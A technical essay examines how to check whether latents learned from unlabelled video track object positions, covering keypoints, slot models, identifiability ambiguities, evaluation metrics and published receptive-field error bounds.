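# Whether latents learned from video without labels track the positions of moving objects, and how to check it without position labels

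## What it means for a latent to track an object's position

A video prediction model is a neural network that takes a few frames of video and predicts either the frames that follow or a compressed description of them. Training compares the prediction with the real continuation and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Nobody has to label the video, because the later part of each clip shows what the network should have predicted from the earlier part. Latents are the intermediate variables that the network computes from the video and that the data do not contain.

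Some latents can come to follow the objects in a scene. For example, a number inside the network can increase as a ball rolls to the right, even though the training data had no position labels, meaning no record from a human annotator or a simulator of where the ball was. An early demonstration of the general effect used angles instead of positions. Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016), in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*, trained a network called PredNet to predict videos of computer-rendered faces turning at random speeds. They then fitted a linear regression from the network's internal units to the angles and speeds that the renderer had used. The fit was generally better than for the same network with random, untrained weights, and the difference was largest for the speed of the sideways turn.

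Saying that a latent "tracks" an object's position can mean several things, and each needs different evidence. The right evidence also depends on which part of the model is supposed to represent the position.

### Three forms a position can take

Some networks contain explicit keypoints. A keypoint is a pair of image coordinates that the model computes for itself, usually from a feature map, which is a grid of activations laid out like the image with one value per location. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Object Landmarks as Structural Representations*, take the weighted mean of the map:

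x = Σ u·D(u,v) / Σ D(u,v)

Here D(u,v) is the activation at column u and row v, and the same formula with v in place of u gives y. A map with weights 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 at columns 40, 41 and 42 yields x = 41. The common version of this step, soft argmax, first sharpens the map with a softmax. Because the step is differentiable, training can use errors in the output picture to adjust the layers that produced the coordinates. But a map with two equal bumps, at columns 20 and 60, yields x = 40, where there may be nothing.

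*Unsupervised Learning of Object Keypoints for Perception and Control* (2019) trains a network to find such points by rebuilding one frame of a video from another. The network erases the features around the keypoints in the source frame and pastes in features from around the keypoints in the target frame, so the rebuilt frame matches the target only if the keypoints are on whatever moved. In *DDLP*, Daniel and Tamar (2023) add size, depth, transparency and appearance to each keypoint and call the result a particle. Daniel, Qi and colleagues (2026) have since applied particles to real-world video with many objects in *Latent Particle World Models*.

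Other networks reserve one feature map or one vector per object and leave the coordinates implicit. *Contrastive Learning of Structured World Models* (Kipf, van der Pol and Welling, 2019) describes a scene with a set of object representations learned from pixels. A convolutional network produces one mask per object, and a small network turns each mask into a vector. *Towards an Interpretable Latent Space in Structured Models for Video Prediction* (Gupta, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) added a position estimate, the centroid of each mask, and penalties that push every mask towards a single compact blob. Slot methods are a looser variant that divides the scene among a set of vectors. Slots separate one object from another, but as Daniel and Tamar point out, they do not model position explicitly. Nothing marks which of a slot's numbers encode the location.

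The least structured latent is a single vector for the whole frame. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) compresses each frame into 192 numbers, none with a preassigned meaning. The model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the latents of the next frame without generating its pixels. If the vector encodes a ball's position, that information may be spread across all 192 numbers.

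### Why prediction favours keeping position

Lotter and colleagues argued that predicting how a scene changes requires at least some implicit model of the objects in it. For example, suppose two frames differ only in where a ball is, and the model gives both the same latents. It must then make the same prediction for both. If the two futures are equally common and training minimises squared pixel error, the best prediction is their average, which shows a half-bright ball in each place. With a ball of n pixels and brightness c on a black background, each half-bright ball is wrong by c/2 at n pixels, so the total squared error is nc²/2 per frame. A model whose latents distinguish the two positions can remove that error, and training pushes it to do so.

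However, this push scales with n. A four-pixel ball in a 64-by-64 frame contributes only 2c² spread over 4,096 pixels, which is a tiny amount. Gupta and colleagues raise this concern about the Atari game Pong, where the ball is the most important object but covers very few pixels.

Predicting latents instead of pixels removes the dependence on size, but the prediction loss alone has a trivial solution in which every frame maps to the same constant. Maes and colleagues therefore add a second term that pushes the latents towards a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. This prevents collapse but does not determine which features the latents encode, and the easiest features to predict are those that hardly change. In an experiment with three dots, *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* (2022) found that JEPA methods captured the stationary dot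 and missed the other two, while a model trained to reconstruct pixels captured both the stationary dot and the one that the actions controlled. *Predictive Closure* (2026) offers an explanation: a fixed background adds nothing to the prediction loss, so the latents can encode it in place of a moving object. It cites a Pong model whose latents encoded the slowly changing score and suppressed the ball. *Contrast encodes inductive bias* (2026) reports a related failure in two contrastive models, which learn by separating true continuations from false ones, on videos of a single wandering dot with noise in every pixel. Training by prediction therefore often favours encoding a moving object's position but sometimes leaves it out, depending on the loss and on what else is in the frame.

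### Why nothing forces x and y

Even when the latents retain an object's position, the training loss doesn't determine how they encode it. Suppose an encoder e turns a frame into latents, a predictor p advances them one step, and a decoder d draws the next frame, so that the prediction is d(p(e(frame))). Let T be any reversible recoding of the latents, such as doubling or warping them. Replacing e with T∘e, p with T∘p∘T⁻¹ and d with d∘T⁻¹ leaves the predicted frame and the loss unchanged, because each T cancels against a T⁻¹. So if the network is flexible enough to implement both versions, the loss doesn't favor latents that encode position in pixels over recoded ones.

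A JEPA is slightly more constrained, because its loss measures distances between latents, so doubling the latents would change the loss. Rotating the whole latent space preserves every distance and leaves a round Gaussian unchanged, so the loss leaves at least the rotation undetermined. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that for an idealised relative of LeWorldModel, under assumptions about how the world moves, only a rotation or reflection is left undetermined.

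Longa and Henriques (2024), in *Unsupervised Object Detection with Theoretical Guarantees*, also note that the fully connected layers in ordinary autoencoders can approximate nearly any function, so by default nothing ties their latents to true positions. Zhang and colleagues warn that keypoints can have the same problem, since outputs shaped like coordinates could still be arbitrary latents. For instance, a network could place a "keypoint" further left when the object is redder. Zhang and colleagues therefore add penalties, including one that encourages equivariance, which means that moving the input moves the output by a corresponding amount.

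Some direct evidence also suggests that large models use other formats, though it concerns motion rather than location. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) found that large video encoders represent the direction of a ball's motion as a circular code spread over dozens of dimensions, rather than as horizontal and vertical components. Speed is available separately.

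### Four claims

The claims that "this latent tracks the ball" might be making are these, from weakest to strongest.

1. Position information is present. Some function, however complicated, recovers the position from the latents.
2. It can be read linearly. A weighted sum of the latents plus a constant gives the position.
3. A particular latent equals the position in pixels. No conversion is needed.
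4. The model uses that latent to predict. Change the latent, and the predicted object moves to match.

Containing an object's position is a weak requirement for a latent, because the raw frame meets it, and so would a network that merely copied its input. Requiring the position to be linearly readable is stricter, because raw pixels do poorly at it. Researchers usually read a quantity out of a frozen network with a probe, a small model trained with labels. In *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026), a linear readout missed an object's position by 84.1 millimetres from raw pixels and by 9.8 millimetres from the latents of V-JEPA 2, a large video JEPA from Meta.

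Each of the first three claims implies the ones before it. Use is a claim about cause and effect, and it does not follow from any of them. Xie and Alanwar (2026) give a clear example of this gap in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, though they test for an object's presence, not its coordinates. They showed V-JEPA 2 videos of a box closing over a ball. Seconds later, a linear probe could still detect the ball from the encoder's latents for the box. But when applied to the predictor's output half a second after the box closed, the same probe detected the ball in only 2% of scenes. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) reports a similar gap in planning. Four working models had nearly the same probe scores, but their success rates on a pushing task ranged from 49% to 93%.

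A model can also use a latent that doesn't equal the object's position. For example, it may predict well from a latent that measures position in half-pixels. The fourth claim, as stated here, requires both that the model use the latent and that the latent equal the position.

### What training leaves open

Between linear readability and equality in pixels lies a set of ambiguities. Suppose an object is truly at (x, y).

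| Left open by training | What the latent might be |
|---|---|
| Constant offset | (x + a, y + b) |
| Scale | (sx, ty), possibly with a different factor on each axis |
| Rotation | (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ) |
| Which latent goes with which object | The ball's position in latent 3 after one training run, in latent 7 after another |
| Which point counts as the position | The centre, an edge, a bright spot on the surface |

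Offset, scale, rotation and reflection are all affine maps (linear maps followed by a constant shift). A linear readout with a constant term can compensate for any of them, so linear readability can't be used to detect them.

The object that a latent tracks can change within a single clip as well as between training runs. Daniel and Tamar note that when a network extracts particles from each frame separately, their order can change from one frame to the next. If a latent follows the ball and then switches to the paddle, the position it records jumps sharply even though neither object made that jump.

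An object's position depends on which point of the object is used. Longa and Henriques consider an encoder whose receptive field, the patch of input that can influence one output, is a single pixel. This encoder can track any pixel of the object, so the latent may be up to half the object's size from the centre. If the object moves without rotating, this is another constant offset. If the object rotates, a latent that tracks a point on the rim circles the centre, and no constant correction removes the error. Position labels also use different points, since a simulator may record the centre of mass and an annotator the middle of a bounding box.

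An unstructured latent vector can also be a general nonlinear warp of the position, which is worse than the cases in the table. Identifiability proofs show that every optimal solution recovers the true variables up to a stated ambiguity. They can rule out some of these cases, but they require assumptions about the network or the motion.

### Measuring the error

Write xᵢ for the true coordinate in frame i, zᵢ for the latent, and bars for averages over n frames. The three common measures are

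- correlation: r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(zᵢ − z̄) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(zᵢ − z̄)²)
- mean squared error: MSE = Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / n
- R squared: R² = 1 − Σ(xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where x̂ᵢ is the estimate under test, either the raw latent or the output of a fitted probe. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and ignores offset and scale altogether. The square root of the MSE is a typical error in pixels. R² compares the squared error with that of always guessing the average position, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than the average, and negative values are worse; a collapsed model in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* scored −6.14.

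Take a latent equal to half the true coordinate plus 10 pixels, and five frames:

| | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True x | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
| Latent z = x/2 + 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Error z − x | 0 | −10 | −20 | −30 | −40 |

The latent z has a correlation of exactly 1 with the ball's position x, so a linear function of z recovers the position. But using z directly as the estimate gives an R² of only 0.25. The mean squared error is 600, a typical error of about 24 pixels, and at the right-hand side the estimate is 40 pixels off. Fitting a straight line first gives x = 2z − 20, which raises R² to 1 and removes the error. Because z and x nearly match when the ball is near x = 20, a spot check on only those frames would not reveal the mismatch.

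An R² is hard to interpret without knowing whether a line was fitted first. If one was fitted to a single latent, R² is the square of the correlation, so an R² should not be compared directly with a correlation. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026), an independent reproduction of LeWorldModel, reports an R² of 0.9977 for position. That corresponds to a correlation of 0.9988, which can be compared with the original's correlation of about 0.996. R² also depends on how spread out the object's positions are. At an R² of 0.9977, the typical error is about 1.4 pixels if the positions have a standard deviation of 30 pixels, and about 14 pixels if the standard deviation is 300.

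### Three senses of "without labels"

All the models above train without position labels, but checking them or converting their latents to pixels may still require labels.

*Unsupervised learning of object landmarks by factorized spatial embeddings* (2017) shows how the three differ. Its network finds landmarks on faces without annotation. The method then fits a linear regression on annotated images to turn those landmarks into points that people name, such as the corner of an eye. The regression performs well with only ten or twenty annotated images, but it still needs those labels to determine offset, scale and assignment. For the half-plus-ten latent, two labelled frames, with the ball at 20 and at 100, would be enough to determine the slope and the constant.

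A good score from such a regression can also hide faults. *Object landmark discovery through unsupervised adaptation* (2019) found that some landmarks were unstable from image to image but still slightly improved the regression, so the score against labels did not measure stability.

Tests without labels can also miss errors. If a latent equals half the object's horizontal coordinate plus 10, shifting the whole video 8 pixels to the right raises the latent by 4, which reveals the wrong scale. But a latent equal to half the coordinate plus 50 would also rise by 4, so the shift doesn't determine the offset. Keypoints have an advantage here because soft argmax outputs a location on the image grid, in the image's own units and axes. That location gives the object's position only if the feature map peaks on the object, which has to be tested.

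## Evidence from inspecting feature maps and ranking predictions

The simplest way to check whether a feature map peaks on its object is to compare the map with the frame by eye. Gupta and colleagues did this in 2021 and reported feature maps that "closely resemble actual object positions". They supported the pictures with ranking scores, which measure how well a model predicts its own latents. Neither the pictures nor the scores measure the distance between a latent and an object.

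### The model underneath

Gupta and colleagues started from C-SWM, the contrastively trained structured world model of Kipf and colleagues. It computes one feature map per object, with values between 0 and 1, and turns each map into a short vector z, which has two numbers in the grid experiments. Then a graph network, which passes messages between every pair of objects, predicts the change Δz in each vector by the next frame. There is no decoder, so the loss compares latents only:

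L = d(z_t + Δz_t, z_{t+1}) + max(0, γ − d(z̃, z_{t+1}))

Here d is the squared distance averaged over objects, z̃ is the encoding of a randomly chosen frame, and γ is a margin, set to 1. The left-hand term is small when the prediction is good. The right-hand term prevents collapse by adding a penalty whenever a random frame lies closer than the margin. Together they favour latents that are predictable and that differ between random frames, but neither term refers to a location.

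### The added terms

Gupta and colleagues subtract a learned background constant from all the maps and scale each map to sum to 1. They treat each scaled map's centroid p as the object's position. Five penalties then constrain the maps and centroids.

| Penalty | What it measures | When it is zero |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Mean squared difference between the map and a Gaussian of variance 0.6 centred on p | The map is a blob of that width around its own centroid |
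| Peak | 1 − the largest value in the map | One cell reaches 1 |
| Sum | How far the map's total is from 1 | The values add up to 1 |
| Overlap | Product of two objects' maps, summed over cells and pairs | No cell is active in two maps |
| Velocity | Squared difference between p_{t+1} and p_t + v_t | The next centroid is the current one plus the velocity |

Another small network computes the velocity v_t from the latents of the current and previous frames. This penalty is added to the loss only in a later phase of training, with a weight of 0.1. In that phase, one variant of the model also adds a decoder and a pixel loss with a weight of 0.001.

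The penalties can't all reach zero together, so training must trade them off. A map with a peak of 1 and a sum of 1 has its entire value in one cell, while a Gaussian with a variance of 0.6 peaks at about 0.27, if the unit is map cells. For position, the important question is whether moving the blob off its object would increase any of the penalties.

### What the penalties leave open

Let q_t be the object's true position, and suppose the blob always sits at q_t + c, where c is a constant such as two cells to the right. The centroid is then p_t = q_t + c, and, as long as no blob runs off the edge of the map:

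- The Gaussian target is centred on p and not on q, so it moves along with the blob and the mismatch stays the same.
- The peak and the sum depend on the values in the map and not on where they are.
- The overlap depends on how far apart the blobs are, which doesn't change if every blob has the same offset.
- In the velocity rule, p_{t+1} − p_t = (q_{t+1} + c) − (q_t + c) = q_{t+1} − q_t, so c cancels.

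A blob at a constant distance from its object therefore does exactly as well as a blob on top of it.

The velocity rule alone permits much more. Suppose p = Aq + b, where A is any matrix, so that the centroid is a stretched, rotated or mirrored version of the position. Then p_{t+1} − p_t = A(q_{t+1} − q_t), and the rule holds if the velocity network outputs A times the true velocity. The network can do this because nothing ties its output to a measured speed. The rule can also hold under nonlinear warps. For any function f, p = f(q) and v_t = f(q_{t+1}) − f(q_t) satisfy it, provided the network can compute this difference from the last two frames.

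The earlier *PVEs* (2017) computes velocity from finite differences in position and trains the encoder to agree with prior assumptions about the physical world. If v_t were p_t − p_{t−1}, the rule above would require objects to keep a constant velocity. That would rule out most warps but not affine maps, and the rule would fail at every bounce.

All five penalties can be as low for maps that ignore the frame as for maps that track objects. Suppose each map always shows a blob in its own fixed cell. The centroids never move, so a velocity of zero predicts them perfectly, and the blobs never overlap. Only the contrastive loss excludes this solution, because constant maps produce constant latents, which would make random frames indistinguishable. But that loss averages distances over the objects, so one map that varies enough can keep the loss low while another stays constant.

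### What ties the blob to its object

The size of the convolutional filters imposes the stronger constraint. In the grid experiments, the frame is 50 by 50 pixels, and the first layer processes it in separate 10-by-10 patches. The next layer only mixes channels within each patch, so each cell of the resulting 5-by-5 map depends only on its own patch.

In Kipf and colleagues' version of the environment, each shape is drawn inside one grid cell, so a cell two places to the right of the triangle receives a blank patch. The filters are the same everywhere, so every blank patch produces the same value, and that cell can't have a high value unless all the other blank cells do too. The peak and sum penalties are large for such a map, so they rule out an offset of one or more whole cells here, although none of the position terms does.

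The position is one of 25 cells, so a map that always picks the right cell has located the object to within a 10-pixel square. The grid test doesn't measure accuracy any finer than that.

The three-body experiment uses a 9-by-9 filter followed by a 5-by-5 filter that moves in steps of five pixels. Each cell of the map therefore covers a patch 13 pixels wide, while neighbouring cells are only 5 pixels apart. A cell can respond to a ball that only touches the edge of its patch, so the blob can sit consistently to one side of the ball. Longa and Henriques prove limits of this kind on the offset. The loss does nothing to remove an offset within the limit.

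### The experiments

Gupta and colleagues tested the model in four simulated domains. In two, either two or three coloured shapes bounce up and down the columns of a 5-by-5 grid without meeting. In the third, at least two of three shapes share a column, so they collide. The fourth is a physics simulation from Kipf and colleagues, in which three balls move under one another's gravity. All reported figures are averages over three training runs.

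The scores come from a ranking test. The model encodes a frame and predicts its latents some number of steps ahead. The test then ranks the encodings of the true future frame and of other frames by their distance from the prediction. Hits@1 is the fraction of cases in which the true future frame ranks first. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1/rank, so ranks of 1, 1, 2 and 4 give a Hits@1 of 0.5 and an MRR of (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.69.

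| Domain | Steps ahead | Hits@1, C-SWM | Hits@1, with the added terms | Hits@1, with the decoder as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two shapes | 1 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Two shapes | 50 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Three shapes with collisions | 1 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Three shapes with collisions | 50 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.31 |
| Three-body physics | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three-body physics | 10 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.27 |

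Gupta and colleagues report that the added terms improved both scores in three of the four domains, including the one with three shapes and no collisions. For that domain, however, the appendix contradicts the text, listing the new model's one-step Hits@1 as 0.10, against 0.50 for C-SWM, and its MRR as 0.05. An MRR can't be lower than the Hits@1, since every hit adds the same amount to both. The new model's entries also equal √3 times the printed standard errors, to within rounding, as they would if they were standard deviations over three runs. They are probably misprints, so the evidence for that domain is the published plots.

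The results also come from only three runs. With two shapes and ten steps, the new model averaged 0.48 and C-SWM averaged 0.21, but the standard error on the 0.48 was 0.22. The one-step differences are more convincing.

In three-body physics, the added terms made the ranking worse, even though the maps looked sharper than C-SWM's. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the balls' motion depends on how they pull on one another and hardly at all on where they are in the frame, and that the velocity network was too simple to model this.

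### How to score 0.2 without following the motion

C-SWM's scores on the bouncing shapes hardly fall between 5 and 50 steps. With two shapes, they level off at about 0.20, whereas guessing randomly among 100 frames would score 0.01. This doesn't fit Gupta and colleagues' suggestion that all the models drift towards random guessing at long range.

C-SWM's scores could be explained by latents that record only each shape's column, which stays fixed for the whole episode, and ignore its vertical motion. Two shapes in different columns can be arranged in 5 × 4 = 20 ways. There are 100 test episodes, so if the test compares one frame from each, about five frames share any given arrangement. Choosing among those at random gives a Hits@1 of 0.20. With three shapes there are 60 arrangements, and the same calculation gives 0.49. From 5 steps onwards, C-SWM scored between 0.18 and 0.23 with two shapes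 and between 0.39 and 0.51 with three. This doesn't prove that its latents recorded only the columns, but latents that did so would give about the same scores without representing the only coordinate that changes.

In *The Impact of Negative Sampling on Contrastive Structured World Models*, Biza, van der Pol and Kipf (2021) found that C-SWM learned this kind of shortcut. When they fixed two of the five movable objects in a grid world in place throughout each episode, Hits@1 for predictions ten steps ahead fell from 100% to 12%. The model had learned to detect the two fixed objects but not the three that moved. During training, the contrasting frames nearly always came from other episodes, and the fixed objects' 600 possible placements were enough to tell most episodes apart. When half of the contrasting frames came from the same episode instead, Hits@1 rose to 95%.

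If the columns alone give a score of 0.20, Gupta and colleagues' one-step score of 0.73 means that their model's latents must also contain some information about vertical position. That is evidence for the weakest of the four claims about tracking, that position information is present.

### Why a ranking can't go further

Rotating or shifting all the latents together, both predicted and encoded, preserves every distance between them, so the ranks don't change. Doubling all the latents doubles every distance, so the ranks stay the same. If the predictions are exact, any reversible recoding of all the latents keeps the score perfect, because the right match stays at distance zero and every other candidate stays farther away.

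In Kipf and colleagues' grid worlds, C-SWM scored 99.9% or more at every horizon they tested. When they plotted the latents of a single object, the points formed a clean grid like the real one, but randomly rotated or mirrored. A latent that increases as the object moves left would score just as well as one that increases as it moves right.

Gupta and colleagues' scores are even further from measuring position, because they compare the vectors z and never use the centroid p. Adding 10 pixels to every p after training would not change any score.

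The result also depends on which frames are compared. Biza and colleagues collected new data from two Atari games, starting the episodes from more varied points. Hits@1 at ten steps rose from 9% to 42% in Pong and from 17% to 97% in Space Invaders, although they had expected the task to become harder. They attribute the rise to more varied frames being easier to tell apart, and therefore proposed a local version that ranks the right frame against others from the same episode. This version better tests whether the latents register small movements, but it still does not detect rotation, shift or scale.

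Kipf and colleagues recommend ranking scores because pixel error can be misleading. One baseline model's one-step predictions ranked almost perfectly, yet its pixel error was several orders of magnitude larger than C-SWM's. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) still uses two ranking scores, Hits@k and MRR. But ranking scores measure prediction within the latent space, so position has to be measured separately. *Binding Actions to Objects in World Models* (2022) reports ranking scores for C-SWM and, for another model, the error of a probe for each block's position.

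Gupta and colleagues ask how accurately their model can predict positions and velocities, but they answer with rankings and pictures. They report no position error in pixels or grid cells in either the main text or the appendix, although the simulator needed the shapes' positions to draw them.

### Looking at the maps

Unlike the rankings, the feature-map pictures at least bear on location. But a handful of frames can't show how often the maps fail, and readers don't know how those frames were chosen. A centroid is also hard to judge by eye.

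Take a 5-by-5 map with a value of 1 in the object's cell and 0.02 everywhere else. Drawn in greyscale, it looks like one white square on black. The 24 faint cells add up to 0.48, though, and they pull the centroid towards the middle of the map:

p = (0.98·q + 25·0.02·centre)/1.48 ≈ 0.66·q + 0.34·centre

An object in a corner cell is two cells from the centre along each axis, so its centroid is about 0.68 cells, or 7 pixels, too close to the centre on each axis. The picture would look perfect even though the coordinates had shrunk towards the centre by a third. Gupta and colleagues' background subtraction and their peak and sum penalties all work against this haze, but they don't report how much of it remained.

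Decoded images have a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues trained a decoder on the frozen latents and found that it redrew the three shapes much better than a decoder trained on C-SWM's latents, even 50 steps ahead. That suggests the latents contain the positions in some form, but it doesn't show that p is right, since the decoder can learn to undo any consistent distortion. Biza and colleagues point out that when a decoded image is wrong, the fault may lie in the decoder or in the latents.

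Inspection is much better at finding failures. In *Slot Structured World Models*, Collu, Majellaro and colleagues (2024) trained C-SWM on scenes in which five objects push one another around. With two feature maps per object, it scored 100% on both Hits@1 and MRR, at 1, 5 and 10 steps, on all three test sets. But the maps showed that the encoder had failed to give each object its own slot and, in their judgement, had not represented useful information. The latents changed by only about 0.00001 from one frame to the next, which was enough for a perfect score because ranking depends only on the order of the distances. A version of their own model also scored 100% on nearly every test, although some of its decoded predictions were plainly wrong.

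Inspecting feature maps can also show when an encoder confuses objects. C-SWM's encoder can't separate two objects that look alike, and in one of Collu and colleagues' examples two red circles activated the same map, which would put its centroid between them. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) adds that, because a slot's index is not a position, the latents of slot models don't separately reveal a drifted wall and a missing object. A person can often see at once which object a map responds to, whether it responds to two, and whether it responds to anything that moves.

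For that purpose, it helps to choose frames at random and include some with objects near the edges, where a centroid that shrinks toward the center has the largest error. It also helps to draw p as a dot on the original frame rather than show only the map, because readers can see a dot 7 pixels from its object more easily than a 2% haze.

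## Proofs that rest on the design of the network

In Gupta and colleagues' grid experiments, the small filters happened to keep each blob on its object. Longa and Henriques designed a network around that effect and proved a limit, in pixels, on how far a latent can be from its object. Their network is an autoencoder, which compresses a frame into latents and redraws the frame from them. Training only compares the redrawn frame with the original, so it needs no position labels.

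### Four steps that shift with the image

A frame passes through four steps.

1. A convolutional encoder turns the frame into several feature maps, one for each object.
2. Soft argmax turns each map into a pair of coordinates. These are the latents.
3. A renderer draws a small Gaussian blob at each pair of coordinates, on an otherwise blank map.
4. A convolutional decoder turns the maps of blobs into a picture.

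Each step is equivariant: if its input shifts by t pixels, so does its output. A convolution slides one filter F along its input x. In one dimension, its output at location i is Σ x[j]·F[j − i], summed over j. Shifting the input by t replaces x[j] with x[j − t], and renumbering the sum gives

Σ x[j − t]·F[j − i] = Σ x[j]·F[j − (i − t)]

The right-hand side is the original output at i − t, so the output has shifted by t as well.

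Soft argmax gives each column u a weight w(u), where the weights sum to 1, and returns x = Σ u·w(u). If the weights shift by t, the result is Σ u·w(u − t) = Σ (u + t)·w(u) = x + t. The renderer is equivariant because a blob's height at any location depends only on the distance between that location and the blob's coordinates.

So if an object moves 5 pixels to the right, its latent rises by exactly 5. This rules out the wrong scales, rotations and nonlinear warps that training normally allows. A constant offset is still possible, because a latent that is always 3 pixels too high also rises by 5.

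The decoder also receives a fixed code for each pixel's location, which it needs to draw a background that varies from place to place. This means the decoder isn't strictly equivariant, although Longa and Henriques describe the whole network as exactly equivariant. Their limit on the offset still holds, because no location code can make a pixel respond to a blob outside its receptive field.

### The theorem

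The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The decoder redraws every object at the position it has in the original frame.
2. Each object appears in at least two different positions in the dataset.
3. No frame contains two identical objects.

Write E for the width of the encoder's receptive field, D for the decoder's and S for the object's width, all in pixels. Then each object has a pair of latents that matches its true position, on each axis, to within

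Δ = min(E/2 + S/2 − 1, D/2 − S/2 + G)

G is a normally distributed random term with the same standard deviation as the rendered blob. It is needed because the decoder can respond to any part of the blob, not only its centre. The theorem doesn't determine which pair of latents goes with which object.

The proof starts with an object at position u. Because the object appears in more than one place, the decoder can't draw it from the location code alone, so the encoder has to respond to some part of it. The encoder can respond anywhere the filter and the object overlap by at least one pixel, so the latent is u + a, where a is at most E/2 + S/2 − 1 in either direction.

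The decoder then draws the object at u + a + b. The whole object has to be within the decoder's reach of the blob, so b is at most D/2 − S/2 + G. The first assumption also requires the redrawn object to be at u, so b = −a. The two shifts are therefore the same size, and that size has to satisfy both limits.

This last step depends on the network being an autoencoder. A video prediction model has a predictor between the encoder and the decoder, and the predictor can add a constant k. The condition becomes a + k + b = 0, so a and b no longer have to be the same size. Only the encoder's limit then applies to its latents, unless training also makes the decoder redraw the current frame directly from them.

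### Working the numbers

In most of their experiments, Longa and Henriques use an encoder field of 9 pixels, a decoder field of 25 and a blob with a standard deviation of 0.8. The table shows the formula's results for these and some other sizes.

| Encoder field | Decoder field | Object | Encoder's limit | Decoder's limit | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 25 | 9 | 8 | 8 + G | 8 |
| 9 | 11 | 9 | 8 | 1 + G | 1 + G |
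| 1 | 25 | 9 | 4 | 8 + G | 4 |
| 9 | 25 | 1 | 4 | 12 + G | 4 |
| 9 | 25 | 24 | 15.5 | 0.5 + G | 0.5 + G |

With the standard sizes and a 9-pixel object, the latent can be 8 pixels from the object's centre. The object extends only 4 pixels from its centre, so the latent may give a position in the background. The theorem allows this even when the reconstruction is perfect.

Shrinking the decoder's field to 11 pixels reduces the bound to 1 pixel plus the Gaussian term, which can still be larger than 1 pixel. In the experiments, decoders sometimes responded to parts of the blob four standard deviations (3.2 pixels) from its centre, which would allow an error of about 4 pixels.

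With an encoder receptive field of 9 pixels and a decoder field of 25, the potential position error is largest for objects 9 pixels in size, ignoring the Gaussian term. The limit on the encoder's error is tighter for smaller objects, while the decoder's is tighter for larger ones. Longa and Henriques recommend a decoder field barely larger than the largest object, an encoder field as small as detection allows, and a narrow Gaussian blob.

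Since correlation ignores constant offsets, it can't reveal an error of this kind, even one of 8 pixels.

### Experiments with known positions

Longa and Henriques first tested the theorem on a white square against a black background, in frames of 80 by 80 pixels. They varied the two receptive fields, the size of the square and the width of the blob one at a time, and trained 20 networks from different random initialisations for each setting. They trained the networks on squares in three quadrants of the available area, tested them on the fourth, and recorded each network's largest error in the test set.

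All the errors were within the bound, allowing up to four standard deviations for the Gaussian term. Where the encoder's limit applied, some networks had exactly the maximum error. Training evidently did not pull the latent towards the centre of the square.

To avoid edge effects, the squares stayed at least 24 pixels from the edge of the frame when the larger field was 25 pixels. This left a 9-pixel square only 24 positions along each axis. If squares are spread evenly over those positions, a constant error of 8 pixels gives an R² of −0.34, so the latent would be a worse estimate than the average position even though it correlates perfectly with the true position.

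For the next experiments, Longa and Henriques used CLEVR, which renders 3D scenes, to make images of a red, a green and a blue sphere. They compared their network with CutLER, an object detector trained without labels, and SAM, a segmentation model trained with labels. The table shows the percentage of errors within the bound, allowing two standard deviations for the Gaussian term. The limits in the second column come from the formula.

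| Object size (pixels) | Limit (pixels) | Longa and Henriques | CutLER | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.0 | 100% | 100% | 83.3% |
| 12 | 8.1 | 100% | 100% | 60.0% |
| 15 | 6.6 | 100% | 75.0% | 54.5% |
| 18 | 5.1 | 100% | 57.1% | 23.1% |
| 21 | 3.6 | 100% | 83.3% | 0% |
| 24 | 2.1 | 100% | 37.5% | 16.7% |
| All | | 100% | 78.4% | 43.5% |

This is a good test of the theorem but a poor comparison of the three systems. The bound comes from the receptive fields of one network, which are unrelated to CutLER or SAM. A detector that was always 4 pixels off would pass at size 18 and fail at size 21, even though its accuracy would be the same.

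The scoring also made it easy for CutLER and SAM to fail. Each error was the largest in a set of 50 images, so one bad image could decide the result. For SAM, Longa and Henriques assumed the second, third and fourth masks were the three spheres, which produces a large error if one of those masks covers something else. They included their own network's results only when it had reconstructed the images accurately enough. They acknowledge that CutLER and SAM generally had low errors.

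They also tried two real videos. One is an overhead view of a car moving a short distance along one lane, with 25 frames for training and 25 for testing. The mean squared error on the test frames was 7.2 × 10⁻⁵ in units of the image size, a typical error of about 0.85% of the image, or 1.7 pixels in a frame 200 pixels wide. Longa and Henriques don't report how far the car moved. If it hardly moved, always guessing its average position would also give a small error. They also edited the latent to draw the car in places it had never been.

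The other video, of two balls in a game of mini pool, has 15 training frames and 11 test frames. The mean squared error was 8.2 × 10⁻³, which corresponds to a typical error of 9% of the image size, more than ten times that for the car. Longa and Henriques nevertheless call the mean squared error very low.

### Which videos meet the assumptions

The first assumption, correct reconstruction, is easy to check without labels by comparing the redrawn frames with the originals. The comparison should look at the object itself, because errors there may barely change an average over all pixels. A 7-by-7 square covers only 0.8% of an 80-by-80 frame, so a network that drew nothing would still get more than 99% of the pixels right. For this reason, Longa and Henriques discarded any run on the white squares with an accuracy below 99.9%.

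If the redrawn object is e pixels away from the original, the decoder's limit grows by e. The bound can be calculated for an unlabelled video because the receptive fields are known from the architecture and the object's size can be measured in a frame.

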